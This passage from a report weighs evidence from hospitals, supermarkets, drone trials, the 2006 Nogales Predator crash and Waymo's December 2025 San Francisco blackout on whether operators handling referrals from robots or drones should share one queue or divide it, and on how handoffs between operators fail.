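
The delays that Kenan and colleagues measured are large enough to affect the choice between shared and divided queues. In the earlier example, two operators were each busy 80% of the time with 2-minute cases. Referrals waited 8 minutes with divided queues, and sharing stopped being worthwhile once it added 13 seconds per case. If every shared case carried the measured delays, the mean wait would be 5.2 minutes in the same room with a shared display, 7.4 minutes in separate rooms and 11.8 minutes with separate displays, so the display alone could determine whether sharing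 helps.

This is only a rough guide. Each operator kept the same robot throughout, so the delays arose when one partner had to continue the other's work. Taking over an unfamiliar machine could well take longer, but the participants were not experts, and a practised crew might need less time. Kenan and colleagues also report scores for pairs, which don't show how much the partners' knowledge differed.

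### The case that nobody takes

No trial measured how often a case went unanswered because each partner left it to the other. Miyauchi and colleagues, citing the Pittsburgh group, mention this "diffusion of responsibility" as a risk of shared robots but did not test for it. The closest evidence comes from the bomb trial, where operators could ignore the commander's questions. Members of pairs answered more of these questions than lone operators did, which gives no sign of the problem. However, a repeated question in a chat window is much harder to overlook than a drone that has silently stopped.

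Locks and leases don't solve this problem either, because they take effect only after someone has claimed a robot. They could even make it worse. Under the rules Adekoya and colleagues describe, an open control panel counts as active use, so an operator who opens a panel and then turns to something else can keep her colleagues from taking over.

An experiment could test for neglected cases by sending identical referrals to pairs of operators who share a list and to pairs in which each case has a named owner. Researchers would record how long each referral waits while at least one operator is free. Queueing theory assumes that this time is zero. A command post could measure it from its own logs if they record when each operator is busy and when someone claims each case.

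## What hospitals and shops show about people working from a shared queue

Physicians and cashiers, unlike the volunteers in the robot trials, share work with the same colleagues for months, and each knows that a colleague may take a case she doesn't get to. Researchers can use their records to test whether people keep up their pace when they share a queue, as the standard queueing model assumes.

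### An emergency department that divided its waiting room

In August 2008, the emergency department of a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Sacramento, California, replaced a shared queue with separate ones. In *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, Song, Tucker and Murrell (2015) measured the effect using patient records from 2007 to 2010. Murrell worked at the hospital.

Song, Tucker and Murrell's working version of the paper (2013) describes the two systems. A nurse graded each arriving patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Under the old system, patients then went back to the waiting room. When a bed became free in the main area, the nurse gave it to the most urgent patient and only then assigned a physician, usually one of four on duty. Under the new system, the nurse assigned the physician immediately after grading. Each physician also got six beds, two stretchers in the hallway and two nurses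 of her own, and could see on the computer which patients were waiting for her.

Under both systems, the nurse assigned patients to physicians in a fixed rotation, regardless of how busy each physician was (the "fairness constraint" in the published paper). This prevented physicians from picking easier patients. It also helps the comparison, because fast physicians did not systematically receive simpler cases.

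But the old system sent each patient with a bed to the physician whose turn it was, even if a colleague had more time, so it was not the shared queue of queueing theory. The department had already given up much of the theoretical gain from sharing, and therefore had less to lose by dividing the waiting room than a command post with a true shared queue would have.

Song and colleagues used a method called *difference-in-differences* because other things at the hospital might have changed at the same time as the queueing system. The method subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Their comparison group was the department's rapid-care area, which treated less urgent patients and kept the old way of assigning them. If stays had shortened by 20% in the main area and by 3% in the rapid-care area, the researchers would attribute a 17% reduction to the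 new system. This assumes that stays in both areas would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

In the published estimate, divided queues shortened the average stay by 17%, or 39 minutes for a patient of medium severity, and the wait by 9%, or four minutes. In the earlier working version, based on 231,081 patients, the stay fell by 10%, or 32 minutes, so the size of the effect depends considerably on the analysis.

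The improvement may be smaller than 17%, because treatment times in the rapid-care area, which served as the comparison group, rose after the change. Song and colleagues suggest that managers had been paying less attention to that area. A campaign to detect sepsis, which began in November 2008 and probably led to more laboratory tests there, may also have contributed. The improvement still seems real, because stays in the main area fell by 12% even without the comparison group, and by at least 7% relative to it when the analysis covered only the three months before and after the change.

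### Why the stays became shorter

Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to ownership, with physicians managing patients' progress more actively when they knew which waiting patients were theirs. One physician recalled often having idle time under the old system but no way to get patients out of the waiting room. "I wasn't in control so I didn't do much," the physician said of speeding up turnover. Song told Knowledge at Wharton that physicians with their own queues began to call for test results instead of waiting for them, because they wanted to free their beds for the next patients.

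The timing supports this account. The wait fell by only four minutes, so nearly all of the time saved came after a physician had begun treatment and could speed things up. The direct evidence is weaker. Song observed the department for 86 hours in the summer of 2012, almost four years after the change, so evidence of behaviour under the old system comes mostly from physicians' memories.

The hospital also changed several things at once, so its records can't separate the effect of a physician having her own patients from the effects of having her own beds and nurses or of seeing the list. For example, a physician with six beds of her own benefits directly from emptying one, whether or not she feels more responsible for the people waiting.

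Song and colleagues checked several less flattering explanations for the shorter stays:

| Possible explanation | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Physicians ordered fewer tests | No significant change in the share of patients who had an X-ray or a laboratory test, relative to the rapid-care area |
| They passed more patients on to hospital wards | No significant change in admissions |
| They sent patients home too early | 2.85% of patients returned within 48 hours, compared with 2.92% before |
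| Care became worse | Patients became less likely to die in the department |
| Physicians worked longer shifts | No significant change |

These checks make it unlikely that physicians saved time by giving much worse care, but they are fairly coarse. The records show only whether a patient had at least one laboratory test, so the checks would not detect a physician ordering two tests instead of four.

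The working version emphasised a different motive, *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort when many people share the work. Physicians received no new patients in the last two hours of a shift. Under the old system, a physician who slowed down shortly before that point could leave more waiting patients to the next shift, but under the new one those patients already had a physician. After the change, discharges rose by 0.12 patients an hour in the last two hours of a shift, and by a further 0.05 an hour in the two hours before that. The further rise would be expected if loafing had stopped, but it amounts to one patient per 20 hours of work, far too little to account for most of the improvement.

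Wang and Zhou argue in *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time* that loafing can't explain the hospital's result at all, because the rotation assigned work without regard to speed. This is slightly overstated, since a slow physician kept beds occupied and so delayed the next assignment. But her colleagues shared the benefit of that delay, so she had little to gain from working slowly.

### Cashiers who share a line

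Wang and Zhou looked for loafing in a Shanghai supermarket, where employees have much less control over their work. Some tills had their own line, while others shared a line in pairs. The two types alternated along the checkout area, and managers assigned cashiers to tills at random. Wang and Zhou matched video recordings from two days in June 2014 with the till records of 4,305 purchases.

The average purchase took 76 seconds at tills with their own line and 80 seconds at tills with a shared one. Wang and Zhou found that service was 10.7% slower in shared lines after adjusting for line length, basket, cashier, till and hour. Without the adjustment for line length, it was 6.86% slower, because shared lines were longer on average and cashiers worked faster when more people were waiting. At tills with their own line, a purchase took about 8% less time with one person waiting than with nobody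 waiting, and about 15% less with two.

The cashiers earned a bonus for each purchase they handled, which should have encouraged them to compete for customers in a shared line. Wang and Zhou conclude that loafing outweighed this incentive. They also found about the same slowdown in short and long lines. If that holds for operators, a surge would make them work faster under either arrangement, but they would still be slower with a shared queue.

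Loafing is not the only possible explanation, because Wang and Zhou started timing each customer when the previous one left. A customer in a shared line doesn't know which till she will get, so she may have to walk over and unpack her basket after the timing has started. The baskets in the two kinds of line were similar, but that doesn't rule out this delay. The closest equivalent in a command post is the time a console takes to load an unfamiliar drone's video and map, which doesn't depend on how motivated the operator is.

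When only one till of a pair was open, Wang and Zhou counted its line as a dedicated one. They also adjusted for each till's usual speed, so their estimate must come from paired tills that sometimes had an open neighbour and sometimes didn't, rather than from all the purchases. Their data can't distinguish a cashier who chatted with her neighbour from one who was avoiding work.

Laboratory experiments can remove such differences. In *Humans Are Not Machines*, Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha (2018) had each volunteer play one of four cashiers in a simulated shop, while the computer played the other three. For each customer, the volunteer moved five sliders to match the prices of five items. In different versions, customers formed one line or four, volunteers could or could not see the lines, and pay was either fixed or dependent on performance. According to Scientific American's *The Science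 of Getting Through a Checkout Line Faster*, 729 people took part, 248 of them in a laboratory and the rest online.

Shunko and colleagues report that people worked more slowly with a single line. They also worked more slowly when they could not see how long the line was, but performance pay could reduce or even reverse that effect. The researchers attribute the results to each person's effort having less effect on how fast a single line moves, and to people getting less visible feedback on that effort.

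Two larger reruns of the online version with visible lines and fixed pay found no significant difference, which weakens the case considerably. Long, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe them in *Replication Report for “Humans Are Not Machines”*. The table shows the median time per customer in the second half of each session.

| Experiment | People | Own line | Shared line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, online | 113 | 15.6 s | 18.0 s |
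| First rerun | 246 | 21.7 s | 21.9 s |
| Second rerun | 252 | 24.6 s | 24.2 s |

The reruns don't rule out a slowdown. From the published standard errors, we roughly estimate that the difference across both reruns is close to zero, give or take about 2.5 seconds, which just includes the original gap of 2.4 seconds. Participants in the reruns were also slower overall and earned $3 instead of $1.25. Because of the pandemic, nobody repeated the laboratory version. Still, the 15% slowdown did not appear in two larger samples, so a planner should not count on it.

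Even a small slowdown can outweigh the benefit of sharing a queue when operators are busy. If sharing made two operators 6.86% slower on 2-minute cases, the mean wait at 80% utilisation would be 5.8 minutes, compared with 8 minutes with divided queues. At 90%, it would be 26 minutes, compared with 18 with divided queues. The larger estimate, a 10.7% slowdown, is almost exactly the break-even point calculated earlier for two operators at 80%.

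Wang and Zhou did a similar calculation for the total time from arrival to completion, including handling. By their formula, two people who were busy about 40% of the time before sharing a queue can slow down the most, by 25%, before sharing stops saving time. At 10% utilisation, the limit is about 10%, because cases hardly wait and slower handling delays every case. Sharing is therefore safest for a moderately busy post.

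### Ownership or a visible queue

Operators who adjust their pace to the situation may slow down when the queue is shorter. Armony, Roels and Song (2021) modeled this mathematically in *Pooling Queues with Strategic Servers*. In their model, people choose how fast to work and care to varying degrees about how long their customers wait and how long the service takes. Someone who dislikes keeping people waiting has less reason to hurry when the queue is shared, so much of the expected gain disappears.

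The model usually predicts almost the same average time from arrival to completion under both arrangements. Divided queues are much faster only if people feel so little ownership that they choose to run at high utilisation, and if they care much more about how long their customers spend in service than about how long those customers wait. The advantage grows if dividing the queue also makes people feel responsible for more of their customers, as seems to have happened at the hospital.

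This model applies to people who can set their own pace. In an article for the business school INSEAD, Song, Roels and Armony say that sharing remains the most efficient arrangement for standard tasks, such as reading out a survey of ten yes-or-no questions. Scanning groceries is also very standard work, so the supermarket slowdown fits this rule poorly unless it came from customers walking to the till.

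More recent experiments cast doubt on ownership as the motive. In *Queue Configurations and Operational Performance*, Song, Armony and Roels (2024) report two online experiments with health care tasks in which people worked faster with their own queues, with no loss of quality. This was partly because they knew better how many patients they had, while people with a shared queue were more likely to underestimate their load. Feeling responsible for the waiting patients slowed people down, perhaps because it distracted them from the patient they were treating.

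When the participants moved from their own queues to a shared one, they stayed fast and still knew their load well, although they felt less ownership of those waiting. Practice may explain part of this. But if people work quickly because they know their load, a command post may not need to divide its queue. It could instead show each operator how many referrals are waiting and how many she has answered.

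Publicly comparing operators' performance might also help. Song's dissertation, *Drivers of Physician Productivity and Performance* (2017), includes a study in which an emergency department made physicians' relative performance public. The physicians then treated patients faster without a loss of quality. Song attributes this to physicians copying their colleagues' better methods, which is more useful than pressure to hurry.

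Colleagues can also slow each other down. Saghafian, Imanirad and Traub found in emergency department records that physicians worked more slowly alongside a faster colleague and more quickly alongside a slower one. The physicians could be loafing in the first case and covering for their colleague in the second. If operators in a command post responded the same way, adding a very fast operator to a shift would raise total output by less than her own output.

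### Which referrals resemble patients

In the hospital's divided queues, each patient got a named physician early, in rotation, but the physicians had not been watching their patients before they arrived. In a command post where each operator looks after certain drones, the operator has already been following a drone when its referral comes in. The study therefore supports naming an owner for every referral as it arrives, but offers no evidence on whether it helps for the owner to have been following the same drone beforehand.

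This matters most for referrals that take a long time and depend on other people. Suppose the drone on the supply road needs a second picture from another aircraft, advice from a lawyer and a commander's approval. An operator who owns the case from the start can request all three at once and call anyone who doesn't respond, much as the physicians chased test results. In a shared queue where operators pick up whichever step comes next, nobody may have a reason to do that. Guiding a damaged drone home and following an unidentified vehicle for an hour are similar cases.

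A referral that takes 38 seconds of steering gives an operator very little to manage. It is more like a supermarket purchase or a set of sliders, for which the estimated slowdown from sharing ranges from zero to about 15%. The hospital study gives no reason to avoid a shared queue for these short referrals, and a moderately busy post would probably gain from one. Operators can't always tell at the start which referrals will be short, so a post could let any free operator open a referral and make her its owner if it isn't settled within a minute or two.

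How a post assigns referrals also affects how operators behave. Sending each referral to the operator who can start soonest keeps waits short, but it rewards anyone who looks busy. Song and colleagues cite research from another emergency department where physicians delayed discharges to look busy when a nurse assigned the patients, and did so less when the physicians assigned patients among themselves. A fixed rotation removes this incentive but lengthens some waits. In Sacramento, physicians departed from the rotation in rare emergencies to help each other. When one physician received three critical patients in a row, two colleagues each took one without being asked.

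Military operators may have stronger reasons than cashiers to keep working hard, since lives can depend on it, but none of these studies tested people under such conditions. The studies also don't show that working faster is safe when a referral concerns a possible target. Cashiers' scanning errors are easy to find and correct, and the hospital could at least count deaths and return visits. An operator who sees a growing queue may approve a doubtful identification she would otherwise have rechecked, so a post that displays the queue to speed up its operators should also review a sample of their decisions.

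## Handoffs between operators of remotely piloted aircraft

Large military drones can fly for more than a day, longer than any pilot can work, so crews hand them from one person to the next every few hours. A shared queue makes such handoffs far more frequent. About half of cases go to someone who has not been following the drone when two operators share the queue, and about three quarters do when four share it.

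Tvaryanas (2006) reviewed the research for the US Air Force in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control* and found no study of how well drone crews manage handoffs. But several accidents had happened during or after handoffs. In some, the receiving control station had the wrong settings. In others, the new operator knew too little about the state of the aircraft's systems.

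Armed forces are still trying out new kinds of transfer. In May 2026, US Marines launched a small attack drone from the ground in Southern California and passed control to operators in a helicopter orbiting miles away. The test was meant to show that such a transfer could work. *US Marine Corps tests using helicopter as mobile drone command center* (Sampson, 2026) gives no figures on how long the transfer took or how much the helicopter crew knew about the drone's surroundings.

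### What has to pass from one operator to the next

The new operator needs more than a working radio link. For the drone on the supply road, a complete handoff would cover five things:

| What passes | Example |
|---|---|
| Control settings | The positions of the levers and switches at the new console, and the route the drone will fly if it loses contact |
| State of the machine | The drone is holding its position and has eight minutes of battery left |
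| Intent | The first operator wanted to see the shape from the other side before the convoy arrives |
| Open decisions | Nobody has settled whether the shape is a trailer or an occupied vehicle |
| Authority | The new operator may send the drone home, but only the commander may stop the convoy |

Software can copy the settings and display most of the drone's state, but the next operator won't know what the first one intended unless she says it aloud or writes it down. If nobody was watching the drone before it stopped, as can happen with a shared queue, the referral has to contain everything the next operator needs.

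### The crash near Nogales

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B on patrol for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced the crash to a mistake during a transfer of control between two consoles.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other. Each console had a lever whose function depended on whether the console was controlling the aircraft or the camera. When it was controlling the aircraft, the lever's forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position cut it off. When it was controlling the camera, the lever adjusted the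 iris and was usually in the middle position.

According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot took over from a colleague at 3:00 after what he called a normal briefing. Soon afterwards his console froze, and he decided to fly from the other one. The checklist for this switch required him to check two settings and match three levers. He checked the settings but, in a hurry, did not consult the list or match the levers. At 3:32:57 he transferred control, and the second console cut off the fuel.

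An engine warning appeared four seconds later, but the pilot did not realise what had happened. The display at eye level showed no engine data, and the warning tone was the same for every fault. The technician in the station heard it and thought the satellite link had failed. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height and, according to the technician, said that the second console had frozen too. They shut down the radio link so that the aircraft would climb and follow its automatic route for lost contact. Without an engine it could only sink, and it was soon too low for the station to reach. An instructor then came in from another building and saw that the controls were in the wrong position. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concludes that the second console had been working, and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly.

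The same man flew the aircraft before and after the transfer, and his intentions and authority had not changed. Wrong settings were enough to cause a crash without any failure of one operator to brief another. In a shared queue, a new operator could face the same problem while also trying to find out what the drone was doing.

The pilot was also poorly prepared for the switch. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B, and he had not completed the training modules on handovers. Customs and Border Protection had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the ground station. The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the missing instructor as the probable cause, and listed the repeated, unresolved console failures among the contributing factors.

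The altitude setting for the automatic route was also wrong that night. The pilot who prepared the flight had entered 9,000 feet, and nobody increased it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher altitude. Yet the pilot who took over at 3:00 recalled that "nothing had changed with the flight". A briefing that covers only changes can miss a setting that should have changed but didn't.

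Responsibility was unclear as well. Air traffic controllers considered the loss of contact an emergency, but neither they nor the pilot declared one. The NTSB found that one of them should have, and recommended that drone crews and controllers meet regularly to define who does what.

After the crash, someone proposed that the software should refuse a transfer while the levers on the two consoles are set differently. That is more reliable than counting on a hurried pilot to remember to match them. But a frozen console may be unable to transmit its lever positions, so the lock would need an override for emergencies like the one this pilot faced.

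In July 2004, the engine of a very similar US Coast Guard aircraft shut down after its crew switched positions, but the crew restarted it. Two such events make it hard to blame the design problem on one careless pilot. Accident reports like these can prove that a particular failure is possible, but they don't show how often transfers fail, because nobody counted the successful ones. The ground station's log listed 16 console lockups since December 2005, but the NTSB does not report how many of them led to a transfer. To learn its own failure rate, a command post has to record every handoff, including the uneventful ones.

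### The first minutes after a handoff

Studies of air traffic control give some evidence of how long operators are at a disadvantage after taking over. Tvaryanas cites a 1959 experiment by Kidd and Kinkade in which controllers performed markedly worse during their first five minutes on duty. The drop was about half as large if they had first worked alongside the outgoing controller, or had watched and listened. In a later study of operational errors, nearly half occurred within 30 minutes of a controller taking over. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if controllers worked in one-hour stints, they would spend half their time in the first 30 minutes anyway.

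If every referral lowered performance for five minutes, an operator who spent two minutes on each case would never recover. This is probably too pessimistic, since the controllers in the experiment took over a whole traffic situation and a referral usually concerns one drone. The remedy from the experiment is easy to apply at a shift change, when the next operator can come in ten minutes early, but much harder in a busy queue, where the next operator is still working on the previous case.

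A post shouldn't simply minimise handoffs, either. Tvaryanas reports that Predator crews' reaction times lengthened by 7% to 18% over an eight-hour shift, and that 92% of these operators described themselves as moderately to totally bored. A fresh operator may notice what a tired one would miss, even if she knows less about the drone.

### Israeli experiments with teams that share drones

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes four studies in a simulated military control room. The researchers first studied how many drones one person could manage, then gradually moved on to how several people could share them. The participants were experienced military operators, unlike the students in most other trials, but only 3 to 10 took part in each condition.

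In the first study, five operators monitored the technical health of several drones. They took 13 minutes on average to find the source of a fault. When the display included graphs of each reading over time, they found the source in less than 5 minutes in 95% of cases. Such graphs might also help after a handoff, because they show the new operator part of what she missed. The second study tested control of the drones' cameras and missions. Ten operators each had to use three drones to guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven gave up.

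The third study compared lone operators with teams that controlled the same number of drones. Both watched a building, reported vehicles that entered or left, and tracked suspicious ones. Some lone operators, but none of the teams, had software aids that, for example, made one drone follow another or moved a camera through a list of points.

| | Two operators, two drones | One operator, two drones | One operator with aids, two drones | Three operators, three drones | One operator with aids, three drones |
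|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles leaving | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed vehicles entering | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Vehicles reported more than once | 15% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| Time until the mission settled down | 10 min | 6 min | 2 min | 13 min | 3.5 min |

Teams of three missed fewer vehicles than lone operators, but they reported a quarter of the vehicles more than once and took much longer to settle down. With four drones, the lone operators felt lost and sometimes ignored one of the video feeds, while teams of four talked constantly and sent many duplicate reports.

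The difference in settling time between the teams of three and the lone operators overstates how much time teamwork adds, because only the lone operators had aids. The fairest comparison is between two operators and one operator without aids, where the gap was four minutes. The study also compared larger crews with smaller ones, so it can't show whether a team should share its drones or divide them. Porat and colleagues conclude that one operator works better when the drones watch overlapping areas, and a team works better when the areas are unconnected. They suggest two drones per operator, with a third when necessary.

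In the fourth study, one operator drove a ground robot along a border fence while another watched for hazards. The robot often stopped late, because the observer had to tell the driver to stop. But a lone operator who did both jobs took 9 seconds to spot a hazard on the fence instead of 3, and missed 5% of hazards instead of 2%. One person who only watched could cover five robots almost as well as the observer had covered one. These results come from only six people in the two-person arrangement and three in the others, but they suggest that splitting the work by skill can be worth the delay.

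### Displays and rules for passing drones on

The group also designed displays to make handoffs easier. *Switch and deliver* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2011) compared three screen layouts for exchanging video feeds. The "Castling Rays" display shows operators which drone has the best view of a target, and Porat and colleagues later called it probably their most successful display.

American and Israeli researchers then tested some of these aids together in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018). Six pairs of young men who regularly played video games shared three or five simulated drones. One partner watched a building in a city and the other a suburban road. Both saw every video feed, but each drone had one owner. To request a drone, the other partner pressed a button, and the owner had to approve the transfer. The researchers told owners to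 hand a drone over if their partner's task had higher priority.

The pairs scored 62% of the possible points when controlling everything by hand and 48% with the Israeli aids. They attacked the right targets in 56% of cases by hand and 32% with the aids. In the city, however, the aids cut the time needed for an attack from 65 seconds to 32. Software that instead carried out whole tasks, such as watching a road, brought the score to 66%, which was not significantly better than manual control. Fern and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to inexperience, since the participants had to learn when each aid was useful. Professional operators might do better, but a post should not assume that a display its operators like will improve their work.

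The approval rule lets an owner finish what she is doing before she gives up a drone, which avoids the kind of interruption that forced switching caused in the MIT trial. But an overloaded owner may not notice the request, so a post that adopts the rule would need someone who can reassign a drone when its owner doesn't answer. Fern and colleagues scored the missions but did not report how many transfers the pairs made or how long partners waited for approval.

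### One pilot with four Predators

The US Air Force tried to make handoffs part of its Predator crews' daily work through a system called multi-aircraft control. In September 2005, testers in Nevada had one pilot fly two Predators at once, and two days later four, according to DefenceTalk's *Predators fly first four ship sorties*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship* explains that the pilot could attack a target with one aircraft while the other three circled. Each Predator kept its own sensor operator, so the system reduced only the number of pilots needed.

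Tvaryanas cites feedback from the test crews that fast-changing missions might require two pilots. A prototype of the ground station therefore had a seat for an on-call pilot, who could take over one or more aircraft in an emergency.

*Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, estimated the pilot's workload with a computer model that adds up the demands of simultaneous tasks, such as navigating and talking, and the conflicts between them. With the help of active Predator pilots, McGrogan and Schneider set the overload threshold at 60. With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, the modelled workload stayed below 25 91% of the time. With four aircraft, it exceeded 60 21% of the time even on quiet missions, and it regularly passed 100 when something happened.

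A separate simulation by McGrogan and Schneider estimated that the system would need 45% fewer pilots if each flew two aircraft, 60% fewer with three and 67% fewer with four. The fourth aircraft therefore saved few additional pilots, even though the simulation assumed that pilots could handle any workload. These results may explain why flying four Predators at once did not become normal, but they come from a student thesis, not an official account of the Air Force's decision. The model also left out anything pilots might do to reduce their workload, such as postponing a task.

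When one of four drones needs full attention, the pilot can pass on either that drone or the other three. Passing on the difficult one takes a single transfer, but the new pilot has to learn a lot quickly. Passing on the three quiet drones takes three transfers, but each needs little explanation, and the pilot who understands the difficult case keeps it. A command post should usually pass on the quiet drones when the problem is something the difficult drone has seen. If that drone is damaged, passing it on may be better. Tvaryanas suggests specialist teams that rehearse rare emergencies, and such a team might understand the fault better than the current pilot.

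### Handoff scripts

Hospitals have tested whether a fixed script makes handoffs safer. I-PASS, a script for doctors changing shifts, covers the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of actions, and what might happen next. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. In 2014, Starmer and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine on 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced I-PASS. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. The spoken handoff took about two and a half minutes per patient, hardly longer than before.

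The hospitals also trained and observed their doctors and ran a campaign to promote the programme, so the script alone may not explain all of the improvement. The study also had no comparison group of hospitals that made no changes. Still, the list of actions and the discussion of what might happen next correspond closely to the open decisions and intentions that a drone operator must pass on. A command post would need to add control settings and the authority to decide to the script.

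A handoff of two and a half minutes is reasonable at a shift change, or for a vehicle that an operator has been following for an hour. It is far too long for a referral that takes two minutes to settle, because 13 extra seconds can cancel the benefit of sharing a queue. For short cases, the screen has to show the same information in a form that an operator can read in a few seconds. The Nogales pilot skipped a checklist that was within reach, so the software should check the few settings that can bring down an aircraft.

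## A case report: the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis send referrals to remote staff, and these usually take seconds to answer. On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and the cars sent more referrals than the staff could answer promptly. Some cars waited at intersections for a reply, and stuck cars held up an ambulance, fire engines and buses. Filings from Waymo and the city make this probably the best-documented surge in a referral system in daily use.

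### What a car does while it waits

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also asks a remote agent to look at the scene and confirm whether the car can safely proceed. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the blackout, calls this a "confirmation check". Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request. The company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current scale.

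Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the usual procedure in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, which Markey's office published in the same file as Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. Agents advise the car but do not steer it. The car keeps trying to resolve the situation while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it does so before an agent replies. A slow reply therefore usually does little harm, but during the blackout slow replies left some cars stopped at traffic lights that had lost power.

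Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, had written earlier in 2025 that he did not know what Waymo's cars do while they wait. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that the answer affects how regulators should classify the cars. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in level 3 of the industry's scale, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car must reach safety by itself.

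### A worldwide shared queue

About 70 agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, although not all the cars are on the road at once. The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and about half are in the United States.

No agent is assigned to particular cars. After answering a request, an agent returns to what McNamara calls a "general pool" and waits for a request from any other car. If an agent takes a break or a whole centre fails, the software passes the work to others. This is a shared queue, except that agents receive only the kinds of request they are certified to handle. The most experienced agents form an Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, which deals with collisions, police and towing.

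Waymo has not published how many agents were on duty on 20 December, how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say how long cars had blocked traffic. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, found that all seven companies he had asked refused to say how often their staff intervene.

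The published figures do not explain the overload. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If half of those crossings had fallen between 5 and 6 p.m., and each had required a 20-second check, the checks would have kept about 20 agents busy. A pool of 70 could have handled this unless most of its agents were already occupied or not certified for these checks. Alternatively, the checks may have taken much longer than usual, or cars may have sent repeated requests at the same intersection.

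### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The times below come from Waymo's filing, the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and text messages in a San Francisco Chronicle story that Mass Transit (2026) reprinted. The *Reply Comments* also cover the police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
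| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power, and city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5:00 | Requests to remote staff rise well above the usual number, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrives 40 minutes late |
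| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a car blocking a fire unit, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car in the way of a fire truck |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | Reports of stuck cars to the city reach their peak |
| 8:24 | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

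Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The cars therefore stood still for at least 53 hours in total. On 9 January, Waymo refused to give regulators the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It disclosed the stoppages three weeks later.

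Several reports have since given the number of stoppages as the number of cars. The SFCTA refers to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", and *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, mentions approximately 1,500 vehicles. Both figures are nearly twice the number of cars in the area, because each car stopped about twice on average.

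More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, including some in which it had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo points out that some stoppages involved cars stuck in congestion rather than dark traffic lights. The total number of stoppages therefore doesn't measure how often cars waited for an agent, and Waymo has not published a breakdown by cause.

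The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures serious undercounts because its staff were too busy to write everything down. It also acknowledges that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout itself.

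City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The others averaged about three and a half, which is still a long time for someone trying to clear the way for an ambulance. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, so Waymo had some warning that the hotline was inadequate for an emergency.

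The two accounts agree on the essentials, which makes them more credible. Waymo had little reason to invent a backlog, and the city's records independently show an ambulance and a fire unit delayed at about the time Waymo says its replies slowed. They disagree about the early afternoon. Waymo reports no notable trouble at dark signals before about 5 p.m., but the city had found a car in the way at 2:20 and begun calling the hotline at about 3. Neither party is neutral, since Waymo wants to show that it was coping and the city wants stricter regulation.

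### Why sharing the queue did little

The worldwide pool may well have delayed the overload, because agents who would normally have been answering cars in other cities could help San Francisco. But once every qualified agent is busy, sharing can't add more. The standard queueing model also assumes that referrals arrive independently, and in this case a single fire caused many of them within a few hours.

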